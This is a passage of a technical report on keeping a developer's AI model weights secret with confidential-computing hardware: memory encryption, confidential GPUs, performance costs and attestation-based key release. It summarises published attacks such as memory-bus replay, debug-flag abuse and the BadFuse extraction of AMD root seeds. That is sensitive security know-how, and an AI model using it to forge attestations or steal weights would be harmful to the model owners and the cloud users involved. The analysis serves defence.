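The first SGX processors did provide freshness. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes their design. Each 64-byte line had a counter that went up with every write, and the encryption used both the counter and the line's address. Writing 4, then 9, then 4 again to the same line would have produced three unrelated ciphertexts.

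The processor also calculated a tag for each line, a short code that depended on the ciphertext, the address, the counter and a secret key. If an attacker changed the line without the key, the tag would no longer match. But the counters and tags took up too much space to keep on the chip, so the processor stored them in ordinary memory. An attacker could restore an old line there together with its old tag and counter, and the check would pass.

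Intel prevented this with an integrity tree. Eight counters share a line, and each line has its own tag, computed with a counter one level up. Those higher counters are grouped and tagged the same way, up to a top level that stays inside the processor, where no one can rewind it. To restore an old line, an attacker must also restore the old counter above it, and so on up the tree, until they reach a counter on the chip and the tags fail to match. The processor then discards the data and locks the memory controller, so the machine must restart with new keys.

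Gueron calculated that an attacker who tried a thousand forgeries a second, restarting after each one, would need about two million years to guess a tag.

The problem is that the tree needs more levels as the protected memory grows. The number of levels can be calculated for a tree with eight branches per node over 64-byte lines. A protected area of 96 megabytes has 1,572,864 lines. Dividing repeatedly by eight and rounding up gives 196,608 lines of counters, then 24,576, 3,072, 384, 48, 6 and 1, which makes seven levels. One terabyte has 15.6 billion lines and needs twelve levels.

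Intel's published design for 96 megabytes has five levels of counters instead of seven, according to Gueron (2016), in *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)*, a set of conference slides. The two results agree, because Intel stopped at the level with 48 lines. These take up 3 kilobytes, which fits on the chip, so the last two levels are unnecessary. With the same 3-kilobyte limit, a terabyte would need ten levels. The table compares the storage:

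| Part | 96 MB, Intel's published sizes | 1 TB, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for the data | 12 MB | 125 GB |
| Lowest level of counters | 12 MB | 125 GB |
| Higher levels in ordinary memory | about 1.7 MB | about 18 GB |
| Top level on the chip | 3 KB | about 1 KB |
| Total overhead | 27 percent | 27 percent |

The percentage overhead stays the same, but on a large server it amounts to 268 gigabytes of memory that the operator has bought and can't rent out. Access also becomes slower. To verify one line in the small design, the processor may have to fetch five more, one with the tag and four with counters. For a terabyte, it may have to fetch ten. A cache of recently used counters usually reduces the number of fetches. Gueron measured an average slowdown of only 5.5 percent on one benchmark, a program that plays Go, but that test used a small protected area. Johnson and colleagues cite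 numerous studies in which the additional traffic slowed down programs that used a lot of enclave memory.

Intel could have kept the tree shallow by storing more of it on the chip. By the same arithmetic, a five-level tree covering a terabyte of memory would need about 30 megabytes of on-chip storage, ten thousand times as much as the original.

Johnson and colleagues openly present the removal of the tree from server SGX as a trade of security for performance.

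The tree detected some software attacks as well as physical tampering. If a host misconfigures memory so that two addresses lead to the same physical location, it can reach enclave data through the second address. The tree would have detected the change. Without the tree, Intel needed an ownership bit like the one in TDX and a startup check for addresses that overlap within the protected range.

Intel did keep replay protection on the link between the two processors of a two-socket server. A link carries messages in order, so a running count at each end is enough to detect a replay. Memory is harder to protect because the processor may return to any of billions of lines at any time.

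### Partial replacements

TDX offers two levels of integrity protection. The default, logical integrity mode, relies on the ownership bit. This protects against the host's software, but the bit is stored in the memory modules next to the data, so someone who controls the wires to the modules can change both.

Cryptographic integrity mode adds a tag to each line. Intel's 2026 paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in another. The tag covers the ciphertext, the address-dependent tweak and the ownership bit, so the processor detects a line that someone has altered or moved. A random guess at a 28-bit tag succeeds once in about 268 million attempts, and Wilke reports that a failed check permanently disables the memory location, so an attacker cannot try every possible tag. The mode also protects better against Rowhammer, a technique in which software flips bits in memory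 by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells.

The tags take up space that the memory modules otherwise use for error correction, so a server in this mode tolerates fewer memory faults. Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, according to its statement on two attacks that use memory-bus devices.

Neither mode provides freshness against such a device. The tag contains no counter, so an old line with its old tag passes the check. In the toy example, the ciphertext 5 at address 2 would have the same tag at time 1 and time 3.

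AMD's newest addition, ciphertext hiding, makes the memory controller withhold a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, which brings SEV-SNP level with TDX and SGX on this point. A virtual machine can refuse to start without it, and the attestation report shows whether it is active. The encryption remains deterministic, so a probe on the memory bus can still detect repeated values. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for such probes.

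Asad and colleagues write that a virtual machine under SEV-SNP reads either the value it last wrote or an exception, "never stale data". This is true only against software attacks. The Reverse Map Table records who owns a page and where it belongs, but nothing about its contents, so the processor would not detect old ciphertext supplied by a device between it and the memory module.

No server processor in these three families has restored full freshness so far. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports that TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP all lack it, and describes a memory-bus device the team built that exploits the gap. Intel's April 2026 paper likewise lists no replay protection against physical attacks in either mode.

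Academic researchers have proposed ways to restore replay protection. *SecScale* (2024) replaces the single tree of counters with many smaller trees of tags and lets the processor use data before it finishes checking them, which hides part of the delay. Chip makers have not adopted the design.

### Debug mode

Each of these designs has a debug mode that relaxes its protection so that programmers can inspect a running program. In TDX, if the debug flag in a trust domain's attributes is set, the hypervisor can ask the TDX module for the decrypted contents of private memory. A similar setting in SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor ask the security processor to decrypt memory. In Nitro Enclaves, debug mode gives the parent machine access to the enclave's console.

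A developer's key must never go to a machine in debug mode, because the host can get the weights just by requesting them. Encryption and page checks still work as usual in this mode, so only the attestation shows that it is on.

An attacker can also target the debug flag itself. On AMD machines, the flag is stored in a metadata page with the hash used for attestation, and only the Reverse Map Table prevents the hypervisor from changing that page. *RMPocalypse* disabled the table's checks and switched on debug mode this way.

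### What speaks for each design

The table applies to the current server versions. "Host" means the operator's software, and "bus device" means hardware that someone has attached to the memory modules.

| | Server SGX | SEV-SNP | TDX | Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Host can't read data or ciphertext; bus device sees repeated values | Host can't read data, but sees ciphertext unless hiding is on; bus device sees repeated values | Host can't read data or ciphertext; bus device sees repeated values | Depends on AWS's hypervisor |
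| Integrity | Against the host | Against the host | Against the host; partly against a bus device in cryptographic mode | Depends on AWS's hypervisor |
| Freshness | Against the host only | Against the host only | Against the host only | Depends on AWS's hypervisor |
| Trusted computing base | Intel's processor and the enclave's code | AMD's processor, security processor firmware, the whole virtual machine | Intel's processor, TDX module, the whole virtual machine | AWS's hypervisor, cards and firmware, the processor, the enclave image |
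| Suitability for a 1 TB model | Poor: tight memory limit, no protected link to a GPU | Good, with a confidential GPU | Good, with a confidential GPU | Poor: enclaves can't use GPUs |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because it excludes the operating system. This makes it attractive for a small program that guards keys, such as the developer's key broker. Serving a large model requires GPU drivers and a lot of other software, and moving all of that into an enclave would make the trusted computing base large again.

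Nitro Enclaves suit the same sort of small program for a developer who already relies on AWS and mainly fears a compromise of its own virtual machines. They are simple to use and have few components.

The choice for the model server is therefore between SEV-SNP and TDX. TDX hides ciphertext from the host on every machine, and with cryptographic integrity it protects memory contents better than SEV-SNP does. However, every trust domain depends on the TDX module, a substantial piece of software, and De Meulemeester and colleagues forged a TDX attestation even with cryptographic integrity switched on.

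SEV-SNP does not use this kind of software monitor, but its security depends more on the settings and on the virtual machine's own operating system, which must shut down after an unexpected page change. On older AMD processors without ciphertext hiding, the host can also collect ciphertext with software alone.

For the example developer, the configuration probably matters more than the brand. TDX with cryptographic integrity or SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding is a better choice than either design with default or older settings. The developer should specify the required mode when renting the server, since some of these features exist only on recent processors and the operator has to turn them on.

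## Extending the protection to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine can be large enough to hold the example developer's terabyte of weights, but a server processor would run the model too slowly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran the Llama 2 language models entirely on Intel processors. The 70-billion-parameter version did not fit in the memory attached to one processor. Spread over two processors under TDX, it took more than 200 milliseconds to produce each word, which is slower than the researchers' figure for human reading speed. The example model has fourteen times as many parameters.

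The weights therefore have to travel to GPUs, which they do over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and its devices. On an ordinary server, the host can read a GPU's memory directly, and a device attached to the PCIe connection can record all the traffic on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100 by IBM Research and Ohio State University, cites earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models from such traffic.

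NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into the GPU itself, which works only with a confidential virtual machine under TDX or AMD's SEV designs. The mode adds NVIDIA's chip, firmware and driver to the trusted computing base.

### From the virtual machine to an H100

When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it carries out a key exchange with the GPU. The host relays the messages but can't work out the resulting secret. The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret, with separate keys for each direction and kind of traffic. Most of the keys are for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU.

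Gu and colleagues, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, NVIDIA's white paper on the subject, describe how data gets across. A block of weights goes through these steps:

1. The serving program has decrypted the block, which is now in the virtual machine's private memory, where the GPU cannot read it.
2. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the block with a session key. It puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the virtual machine shares with the host and the GPU.
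3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. The host can read the staging buffer and a device on the connection can record the transfer, but both get only ciphertext.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes it to the compute protected region, a part of the GPU's memory that is closed to the outside.
5. The GPU's cores read the unencrypted weights from that region and compute with them.

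This encryption is stronger than the memory encryption on the server's processor. It uses AES-GCM, which gives every message a number N and encrypts the i-th 16-byte block P of the message as

C = P ⊕ AES<sub>K</sub>(N, i)

Because N goes up with every message, the same weights sent twice produce unrelated ciphertexts. The GPU keeps its own count, so if the host replays an old message, the GPU checks it against a later number and rejects it. This replay protection adds as little overhead here as it does on the link between two processors.

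### What protects the weights inside the GPU

The GPU's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to use them. Some descriptions call GPU memory encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) does so in its introduction, but its list of encrypted boundaries does not include GPU memory.

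Access controls protect this memory from software. According to an ACM Queue article on the H100's design, a firewall on the PCIe side blocks the CPU from the whole compute protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. A second firewall blocks other GPUs. The GPU also confines its own computing cores to the protected region, so a program can't write secrets to the unprotected part. After a reset, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible again.

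The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) relies on its packaging for protection against physical attack. Ordinary server memory sits in slots, where an attacker can insert an interposer, but HBM does not. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not promise protection against such attacks.

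| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the processor chip | No | Access checks |
| The virtual machine's private memory | Yes, deterministically | Checks on page ownership |
| Staging buffer and PCIe | Yes, with a fresh message number each time | Detection of altered and replayed messages |
| GPU memory (HBM) | No | Firewalls and packaging |

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's control address space from the host, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, the share fell to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations, and nearly all the others returned zero. The registers that still returned non-zero values help manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what each one does.

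Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's hardware debugging port and its performance counters, whose readings could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on but leaves encryption on. The key broker can detect this mode from the GPU's attestation report and should refuse a GPU that is in it, just as it should refuse a processor in debug mode.

### Eight GPUs and the links between them

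The example model needs 125 gigabytes of memory on each of eight GPUs. An H100 has 80, so the developer would have to use the later H200, which has 141, or the B200, which has about 183. The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results many times per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software for Hopper allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode described in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted to avoid slowing it down.

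Traffic over NVLink is unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues point out that someone who can tap NVLink or a switch might read or change it. A tap usually threatens the data owner more than the model owner, because each GPU normally receives its share of the weights over encrypted PCIe and keeps it, so NVLink mostly carries values computed from users' requests. However, if the serving software loads the weights onto one GPU and copies them to the others over NVLink, the weights are exposed too.

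Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in hardware, at nearly the full speed of the link according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Up to eight GPUs can belong to one confidential virtual machine with all their connections encrypted, which is a clear reason to choose Blackwell over Hopper for the example server.

Blackwell was also meant to remove the staging buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine checks a device and then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe traffic. The processor must support this too, through Intel's TDX Connect or AMD's SEV-TIO. This would eliminate a copy and a round of software encryption, and programmers would no longer have to decide which data to protect. But it would give the GPU access to private memory, so a compromised GPU could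 do more harm. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found staging buffers in use and wrote that TDISP support was not yet shipping for their system.

NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing from one server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink connections between them. A model too large for eight GPUs could stay within one protected system. Encrypting the buses does not by itself encrypt the memory inside each GPU package.

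### Sharing a GPU and using other accelerators

Customers can't currently share a GPU in confidential mode, though NVIDIA once planned to let them. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that the company's H100 white paper presented several tenants on a single GPU as a use of the technology. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, however, each virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs. This protects weights well against co-tenants, because no other customer can run code on the chip that holds them.

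One program typically serves all of a model's users, and confidential mode does not separate them from each other. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this by using a known flaw in vLLM, a popular serving program, to take it over and make it reuse the first user's stored data for everyone else. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both were greeted as Alice. The paper's remedy puts a small trusted monitor in charge of the GPU and keeps the serving program outside the protected area, where it handles only encrypted user data.

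The H100's confidential-computing design was the first commercial one for GPUs, according to Gu and colleagues, and its properties don't carry over to other companies' chips. AMD's SEV-TIO could mislead a buyer because this feature of AMD's server processors admits a device to a confidential virtual machine, but the device still needs its own means of protecting the data it holds. As with an H100, a developer considering AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs, its machine-learning chips, should ask for documentation of whether the host can reach the chip's memory, which links are encrypted, and whether the chip signs its own attestation.

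### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. Chrapek and colleagues measured 4 to 8 percent lower throughput on H100s. The loss shrank as inputs grew and as the GPU processed more requests together in a batch. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) compared a confidential virtual machine and GPU with an unprotected pair, using one H200 and a model of 8 billion parameters. The confidential pair's throughput was 62.8 percent lower with one request at a time and 35.0 percent lower with batches of 64.

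Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, looked for the causes. They used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s, and ran each test with confidential computing on and off while keeping the disks, the models and the GPUs the same. Calculation on the GPU itself was practically as fast as before. The time went into communication, and three causes explain most of the loss in serving:

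| Cause | Measured effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted commands from processor to GPU | Each command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 | Record a sequence of commands and submit it all at once |
| The processor waits for each new token to be copied back | 34 to 39 percent less throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU | Move the copying to a separate thread |
| Encrypted NVLink | About 3 percent less throughput for a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | Reduce traffic between GPUs; software can't remove the rest |

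A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) per step for every request in the batch, and each step can involve nearly two hundred commands to the GPU. NVIDIA's software can record these commands as a "CUDA graph" and replay them with a single submission. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long without a CUDA graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

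The second cause is that the GPU sits idle while the latest tokens are copied back to the processor. Serving programs normally make this copy while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the copy goes through the staging buffer and the program has to wait for it. With the copying moved to another thread and the other fixes applied, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1 percent of its performance in most tests and 6.5 percent in the worst.

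These software effects probably explain much of the disagreement between the published figures. The 35 percent loss that Schambach and colleagues measured at their largest batch is close to what Asad and Grunseid found with standard software. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98 percent of normal performance is close to Asad and Grunseid's results after the fixes. Nobody has yet rerun the older tests with the fixes, so this explanation remains an inference.

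Larger batches reduce the loss because the extra time for commands is the same for each step, however many requests the step serves. If a step takes t milliseconds without protection and c milliseconds more with it, the share of throughput lost is

c / (t + c)

In one test with eight requests at a time, t was 4.51 milliseconds and c was 2.28, a loss of 34 percent. A larger batch makes the step longer but needs no more commands. If t were 13 milliseconds, the same c would cause a loss of 15 percent, about what Asad and Grunseid project for batches of the size used in production. Long inputs should also reduce the percentage loss, since they give the GPU more work per command.

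The overhead of NVLink encryption does not shrink as batches grow, because a larger batch also sends more data between the GPUs. In the tests with the 229-billion-parameter model, recorded commands and the other fixes had already removed most of the fixed overhead. The performance loss was about zero with one to eight simultaneous requests, rose to 5.4 percent at 64, and stayed at that level with more requests.

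The length of the answers matters more. The GPUs exchange a lot of data before the first token, when the model processes the whole input at once, but little for each later token. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens but 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048.

GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout training. Training was 11 to 13 percent slower in two of the three setups that Asad and Grunseid tested, and 24 percent slower in the third, which used a more compact number format.

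### The bill for the example server

Encryption makes the model slower to load at startup. In Asad and Grunseid's dedicated transfer test, the encrypted path from processor to GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, and one GPU can't go faster because its encryption runs on a single processor core. Each GPU has its own path, so eight GPUs loading 125 gigabytes each at the same time need about 12.5 seconds. At the 3.5 gigabytes per second reported elsewhere in the paper, they would need 36 seconds. Unprotected GPUs need 2.4 seconds. Either delay is minor if the server runs for days.

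For serving, the best available guide is the result for the 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. It suggests a loss of around 3 percent for the developer, with well-configured software and answers of normal length. This is an extrapolation, since the example model is more than four times as large and may divide its work differently. Running the smaller model on four GPUs halved the loss to 1.5 percent, but four B200s have 732 gigabytes of memory, too little for the example weights.

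Suppose the developer's traffic would fill 100 unprotected servers:

| Situation | Throughput lost | Protected servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-configured software, long answers | 3 percent | 104 |
| Well-configured software, short answers | 14.4 percent | 117 |
| Standard software, if the single-GPU result carries over | 35 percent | 154 |

Slowdowns this small are a weak argument against protecting the weights, but a developer who turns on confidential mode without adjusting the serving software could pay for fifty extra servers.

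The estimate covers models that fit in one server. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, so data for another server has to pass through the processors and their staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make it harder to spread one service over several servers, but they did not measure the effect.

### What outsiders can check

Gu and colleagues carried out the most detailed independent analysis in this area. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, recorded its communication with an H100, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor as a hostile host would. They found several leaks around the encrypted data but did not extract any weights.

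The clearest weakness is in the queue through which the driver sends management commands to the GPU. The contents of the commands are encrypted, but their headers and the positions of the next entries to read and write are not. A host can find the queue easily, because a table that lists the queue's parts begins with the table's own address. It can then follow the GPU's activity and often infer the type of command. By changing the positions, the host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which would weaken integrity even though the host can't forge a command.

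A similar weakness affects the wiping of GPU memory. The driver signs its wipe commands, so the host cannot alter them. The security engine that carries them out can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, and it reports completion with an unprotected signal. A host that tampers with this signal might mislead the driver about whether a wipe has finished. The researchers also found that how long some transfers take reveals their approximate size.

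The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the headers and signals and hiding the timing differences. Their paper doesn't include a response from the company. Newer driver versions have separate keys for wiping, one of which is not yet in use. The researchers speculate that NVIDIA may intend to use it to encrypt the commands.

For a model owner, the most important result is that Gu and colleagues could not determine whether weights are protected on their way to the GPU. Weights get there through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers could see CUDA fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but not how it used them for each kind of data, so they rated the confidentiality and integrity of this path as unknown. NVIDIA says in its white paper that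 the path encrypts and signs models. The researchers' observations are consistent with that claim but do not independently confirm it.

The firmware inside the GPU is closed as well. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents even differ on which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report. The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, which prevents a host from loading a modified version but does not protect against mistakes in NVIDIA's own firmware.

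Researchers have attacked NVIDIA GPUs in other settings. Gu and colleagues list examples from 2022 to 2024, including leaks through shared caches, weak separation between the parts of a divided GPU, and code injection. These attacks typically require running programs on the victim's GPU. A co-tenant can't do that while each virtual machine has its GPUs to itself, but an intruder inside the victim's virtual machine can.

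That intruder would hardly need such an attack, because the virtual machine contains the session keys and, during loading, the weights. The GPU's protection is therefore only as good as the processor's. NVIDIA's white paper lists protection against interposers on the server's main memory as a goal, but NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD for this, and neither promises it.

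## Checking the machine before releasing the key

The example developer has encrypted and uploaded its weights, but its key broker still holds the key. The broker should send the key only to a genuine TEE that runs approved code on current firmware, with its GPUs in confidential mode. The attestation steps below follow SEV-SNP, mainly as Asad and colleagues describe it. TDX uses the same basic sequence under different names.

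### How the hardware measures the code

While the host builds the virtual machine, AMD's security processor keeps a running hash of the initial memory. For each page that the host loads, it calculates

D<sub>new</sub> = SHA-384(D<sub>old</sub>, hash of the page's contents, address, type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. Each hash value depends on the one before it, so the final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a byte, moves a page or loads the pages in a different order.

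A typical measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the operating system kernel with its startup files and settings, and the initial contents of the processor's registers. It doesn't cover anything the virtual machine loads later. If the developer left the serving program on an ordinary disk image, the host could replace the program without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the developer can put a hash of the disk's contents in the measured part and have the kernel check each block against it.

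The developer can also sign the expected measurement in advance, in a structure called an identity block. The security processor then won't start a virtual machine that doesn't match. Without an identity block, a modified program runs until someone checks its report, but this does little harm here because the program has no secrets until it receives the key.

### Requesting a signed report

The program in the virtual machine contacts the broker, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The program creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It then requests a report from the security processor over a channel that the hypervisor can't read or alter. The request can include 64 bytes of the program's choice, and the program uses them for a hash of the nonce and its public key. The security processor copies these bytes into the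 report before signing it.

The nonce proves that the report is new. Without it, an attacker who broke into an approved virtual machine last month and took its private key could present last month's report again.

The public key determines who can open the broker's reply. If the report didn't cover it, the host could forward a genuine report together with a public key of its own, and the broker would encrypt the weights' key for the host.

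### Checking the report

The software that checks a report, called the verifier, can be part of the key broker. The security processor normally signs the report with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which is different for every chip and every combination of firmware versions. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key for each processor family, which in turn certifies each VCEK in that family. The verifier should store its own copy of AMD's root certificate. If it downloaded the certificate each time, someone who controlled the network could substitute a false one and sign everything below it.

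A valid signature shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, so the verifier must also check the contents:

| Check | What it rules out | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Software that imitates an AMD processor | The host runs an ordinary virtual machine and reads the key from its memory |
| AMD's revocation list | Chips whose certificates AMD has withdrawn | A thief signs reports with a key that AMD knows to be stolen |
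| Measurement | Altered or unknown code | A malicious program receives the key and copies out the weights |
| Debug flag | Debug mode | The host asks the security processor for the decrypted memory |
| Minimum firmware versions | Firmware with known flaws | The host installs old firmware and uses a published attack |
| Platform settings | Missing protections, such as ciphertext hiding | A genuine, updated machine runs with weaker protection than the developer expects |
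| Nonce and public key | Old reports and substituted keys | The key goes to someone other than the approved program |

Version numbers don't always show whether a machine has a particular fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a separate platform information bit for a mitigation the company released in December 2025. The newest report format also records which mitigations are active, so a verifier can tell a machine that has applied a fix from one that only runs newer firmware.

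### Checking the GPUs

The processor's report doesn't cover the firmware or settings of the eight GPUs, so each GPU signs its own report. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature, the firmware version, and whether the GPU is in confidential mode with developer mode off. Without these checks, an approved virtual machine could decrypt the weights and then send them to a GPU whose memory the host can read.

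The verifier also needs to know that the reports come from GPUs in this server, because the host could otherwise supply reports from well-configured GPUs elsewhere. The virtual machine can establish this because NVIDIA's driver inside it sets up an encrypted session with each GPU. The program collects a report from every GPU in these sessions. It then lists the reports in a document and includes its hash in the data that the security processor signs. Asad and colleagues describe this technique for attaching any additional claims to a report. The verifier can rely on the list because the measurement shows that an approved program compiled it.

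Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which the accelerator proves its identity directly to the key service and decrypts the weights itself. The server's processor would then only pass on ciphertext and wouldn't need a TEE. With NVIDIA's current design, the weights pass through the virtual machine in readable form, so the broker has to approve both the virtual machine and the accelerator.

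### Releasing the key

If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the 32-byte key with the program's public key and sends it to the program. Only the program has the private key needed to decrypt it. The developer can add another layer of protection by storing the weights' key next to the weights, encrypted with a master key that never leaves the broker. The program then sends this encrypted key along with its report, and the broker decrypts it, encrypts it again with the program's public key, and sends it back.

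Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the broker:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient option, since some of these services can check attestations themselves. However, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without any TEE.
- **A machine that the developer controls.** Nobody can bypass the checks by editing a cloud policy, but the developer has to protect the keys, secure the connection and write a correct verifier, all of which are difficult.
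- **Inside a TEE.** The key is created in protected memory and never leaves it. RAND's report on securing model weights in effect requires this for its two highest security levels. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the developer must keep one running continuously or find another way to preserve the key.

For the example developer, the provider's key service is the weakest choice because it gives the provider control over both the server and the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each key release, wherever the broker runs. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs the key. This is practical because a server that runs for weeks may need the key only once.

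### How AMD's versioned key works

Before SEV-SNP, an AMD chip signed all its reports with one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and forge reports for any firmware version. Firmware updates didn't prevent this because the key stayed the same.

The VCEK solves this by depending on the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the first SEV-SNP processors derive it. Each chip has a secret 32-byte root seed, R, in its fuses, tiny components that can be set once and not changed back. When the chip starts, permanent code called the BootROM reads R and hashes it repeatedly. Slightly simplified, firmware with security version v receives the seed

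S<sub>v</sub> = H<sup>255−v</sup>(R)

Here H is the hash function, the exponent is the number of times the BootROM applies it, and v ranges from 0 to 255. Newer firmware therefore gets a seed with fewer hashes:

| Firmware version | Times the BootROM hashes R | Seeds that this firmware can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 247 | Version 8 and older |
| 9 | 246 | Version 9 and older |
| 10 | 245 | Version 10 and older |
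| 255 | 0 | All versions |

Suppose version 9 has a flaw that lets an attacker extract its seed. The attacker can hash that seed to get the seed for version 8, but getting the seed for version 10 would mean reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. Once AMD fixes the flaw in version 10 and the developer makes version 10 the minimum, the attacker can no longer sign an acceptable report.

AMD deliberately lets newer firmware derive the seeds for older versions, so that after an update the machine can keep signing with the previous version's key until AMD's servers supply certificates for the new keys. The verifier should therefore require the signing key's firmware version to meet its minimum.

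The actual derivation has three such chains in sequence, for the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode (the low-level code that implements its instructions). Updating any of these components changes the VCEK.

### BadFuse

The scheme depends entirely on keeping R secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Other researchers had previously done this by disturbing the chip's power supply, which requires physical access. Shen and Qin's attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against a host with these powers.

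The first of the attack's two parts, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the BootROM decrypts firmware. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. It is still exploitable because nobody can change the BootROM after manufacture and a host can install an older bootloader on Milan. AMD responded to the flaw in 2021 by ending its distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. A host that returns to the old bootloader gets only the seed for the lowest version. Shen and Qin consider this defence effective as long as R remains secret.

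BadFuse, the second part, obtains R. After the BootROM has used the secret fuses, it blocks all reading of them but not writing. Shen and Qin found that they could exploit this to make the chip accept their own firmware as version 255, whose seed is equivalent to R. They could also infer R from how changes to the fuses affected the derived keys. AMD had designed error checks that would have hindered this inference, but they were switched off.

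Firmware updates cannot restore trust in a chip once an attacker knows its root seed, R. An update normally works by moving the chip to a seed that the attacker can't compute, but an attacker with R can compute the seed for every version. If AMD releases version 11 and the developer requires it, the attacker hashes R 244 times and signs a report for version 11. They can do the same for versions that don't exist yet. The signature is valid, so the verifier can't detect the forgery from the report.

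The forged report could come from a computer other than the server the developer rented. Someone could buy a used Milan processor, extract its seed and imitate an approved virtual machine on an ordinary computer. If the broker accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, it would send the key to that computer. AMD can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after learning that someone has extracted the seed.

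Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that an internal expert believed no action was necessary because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a previously disclosed vulnerability. In May, AMD wrote in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that MilanLaunchy was a legacy attack it had mitigated in 2021 and that the attack was not possible on newer firmware.

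This is true of newer firmware, but a hostile host chooses which firmware to install. After the 2021 mitigation, a host could still return to the old bootloader, but the attestation report would show the old version. With R, the host can forge a report that shows the new version, so BadFuse defeats the mitigation that AMD's reply relies on.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. For future chips, they recommend blocking writes to the seed's fuses and making the error checks mandatory. They also discuss deriving the signing key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware would then get the wrong key. However, updated machines could no longer sign with an older version's key, and AMD couldn't publish several releases under one version number.

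The example developer should reject all reports from Milan processors. This would probably exclude few suitable servers, since a server with B200 GPUs normally has a much newer processor.

### Missing reference values

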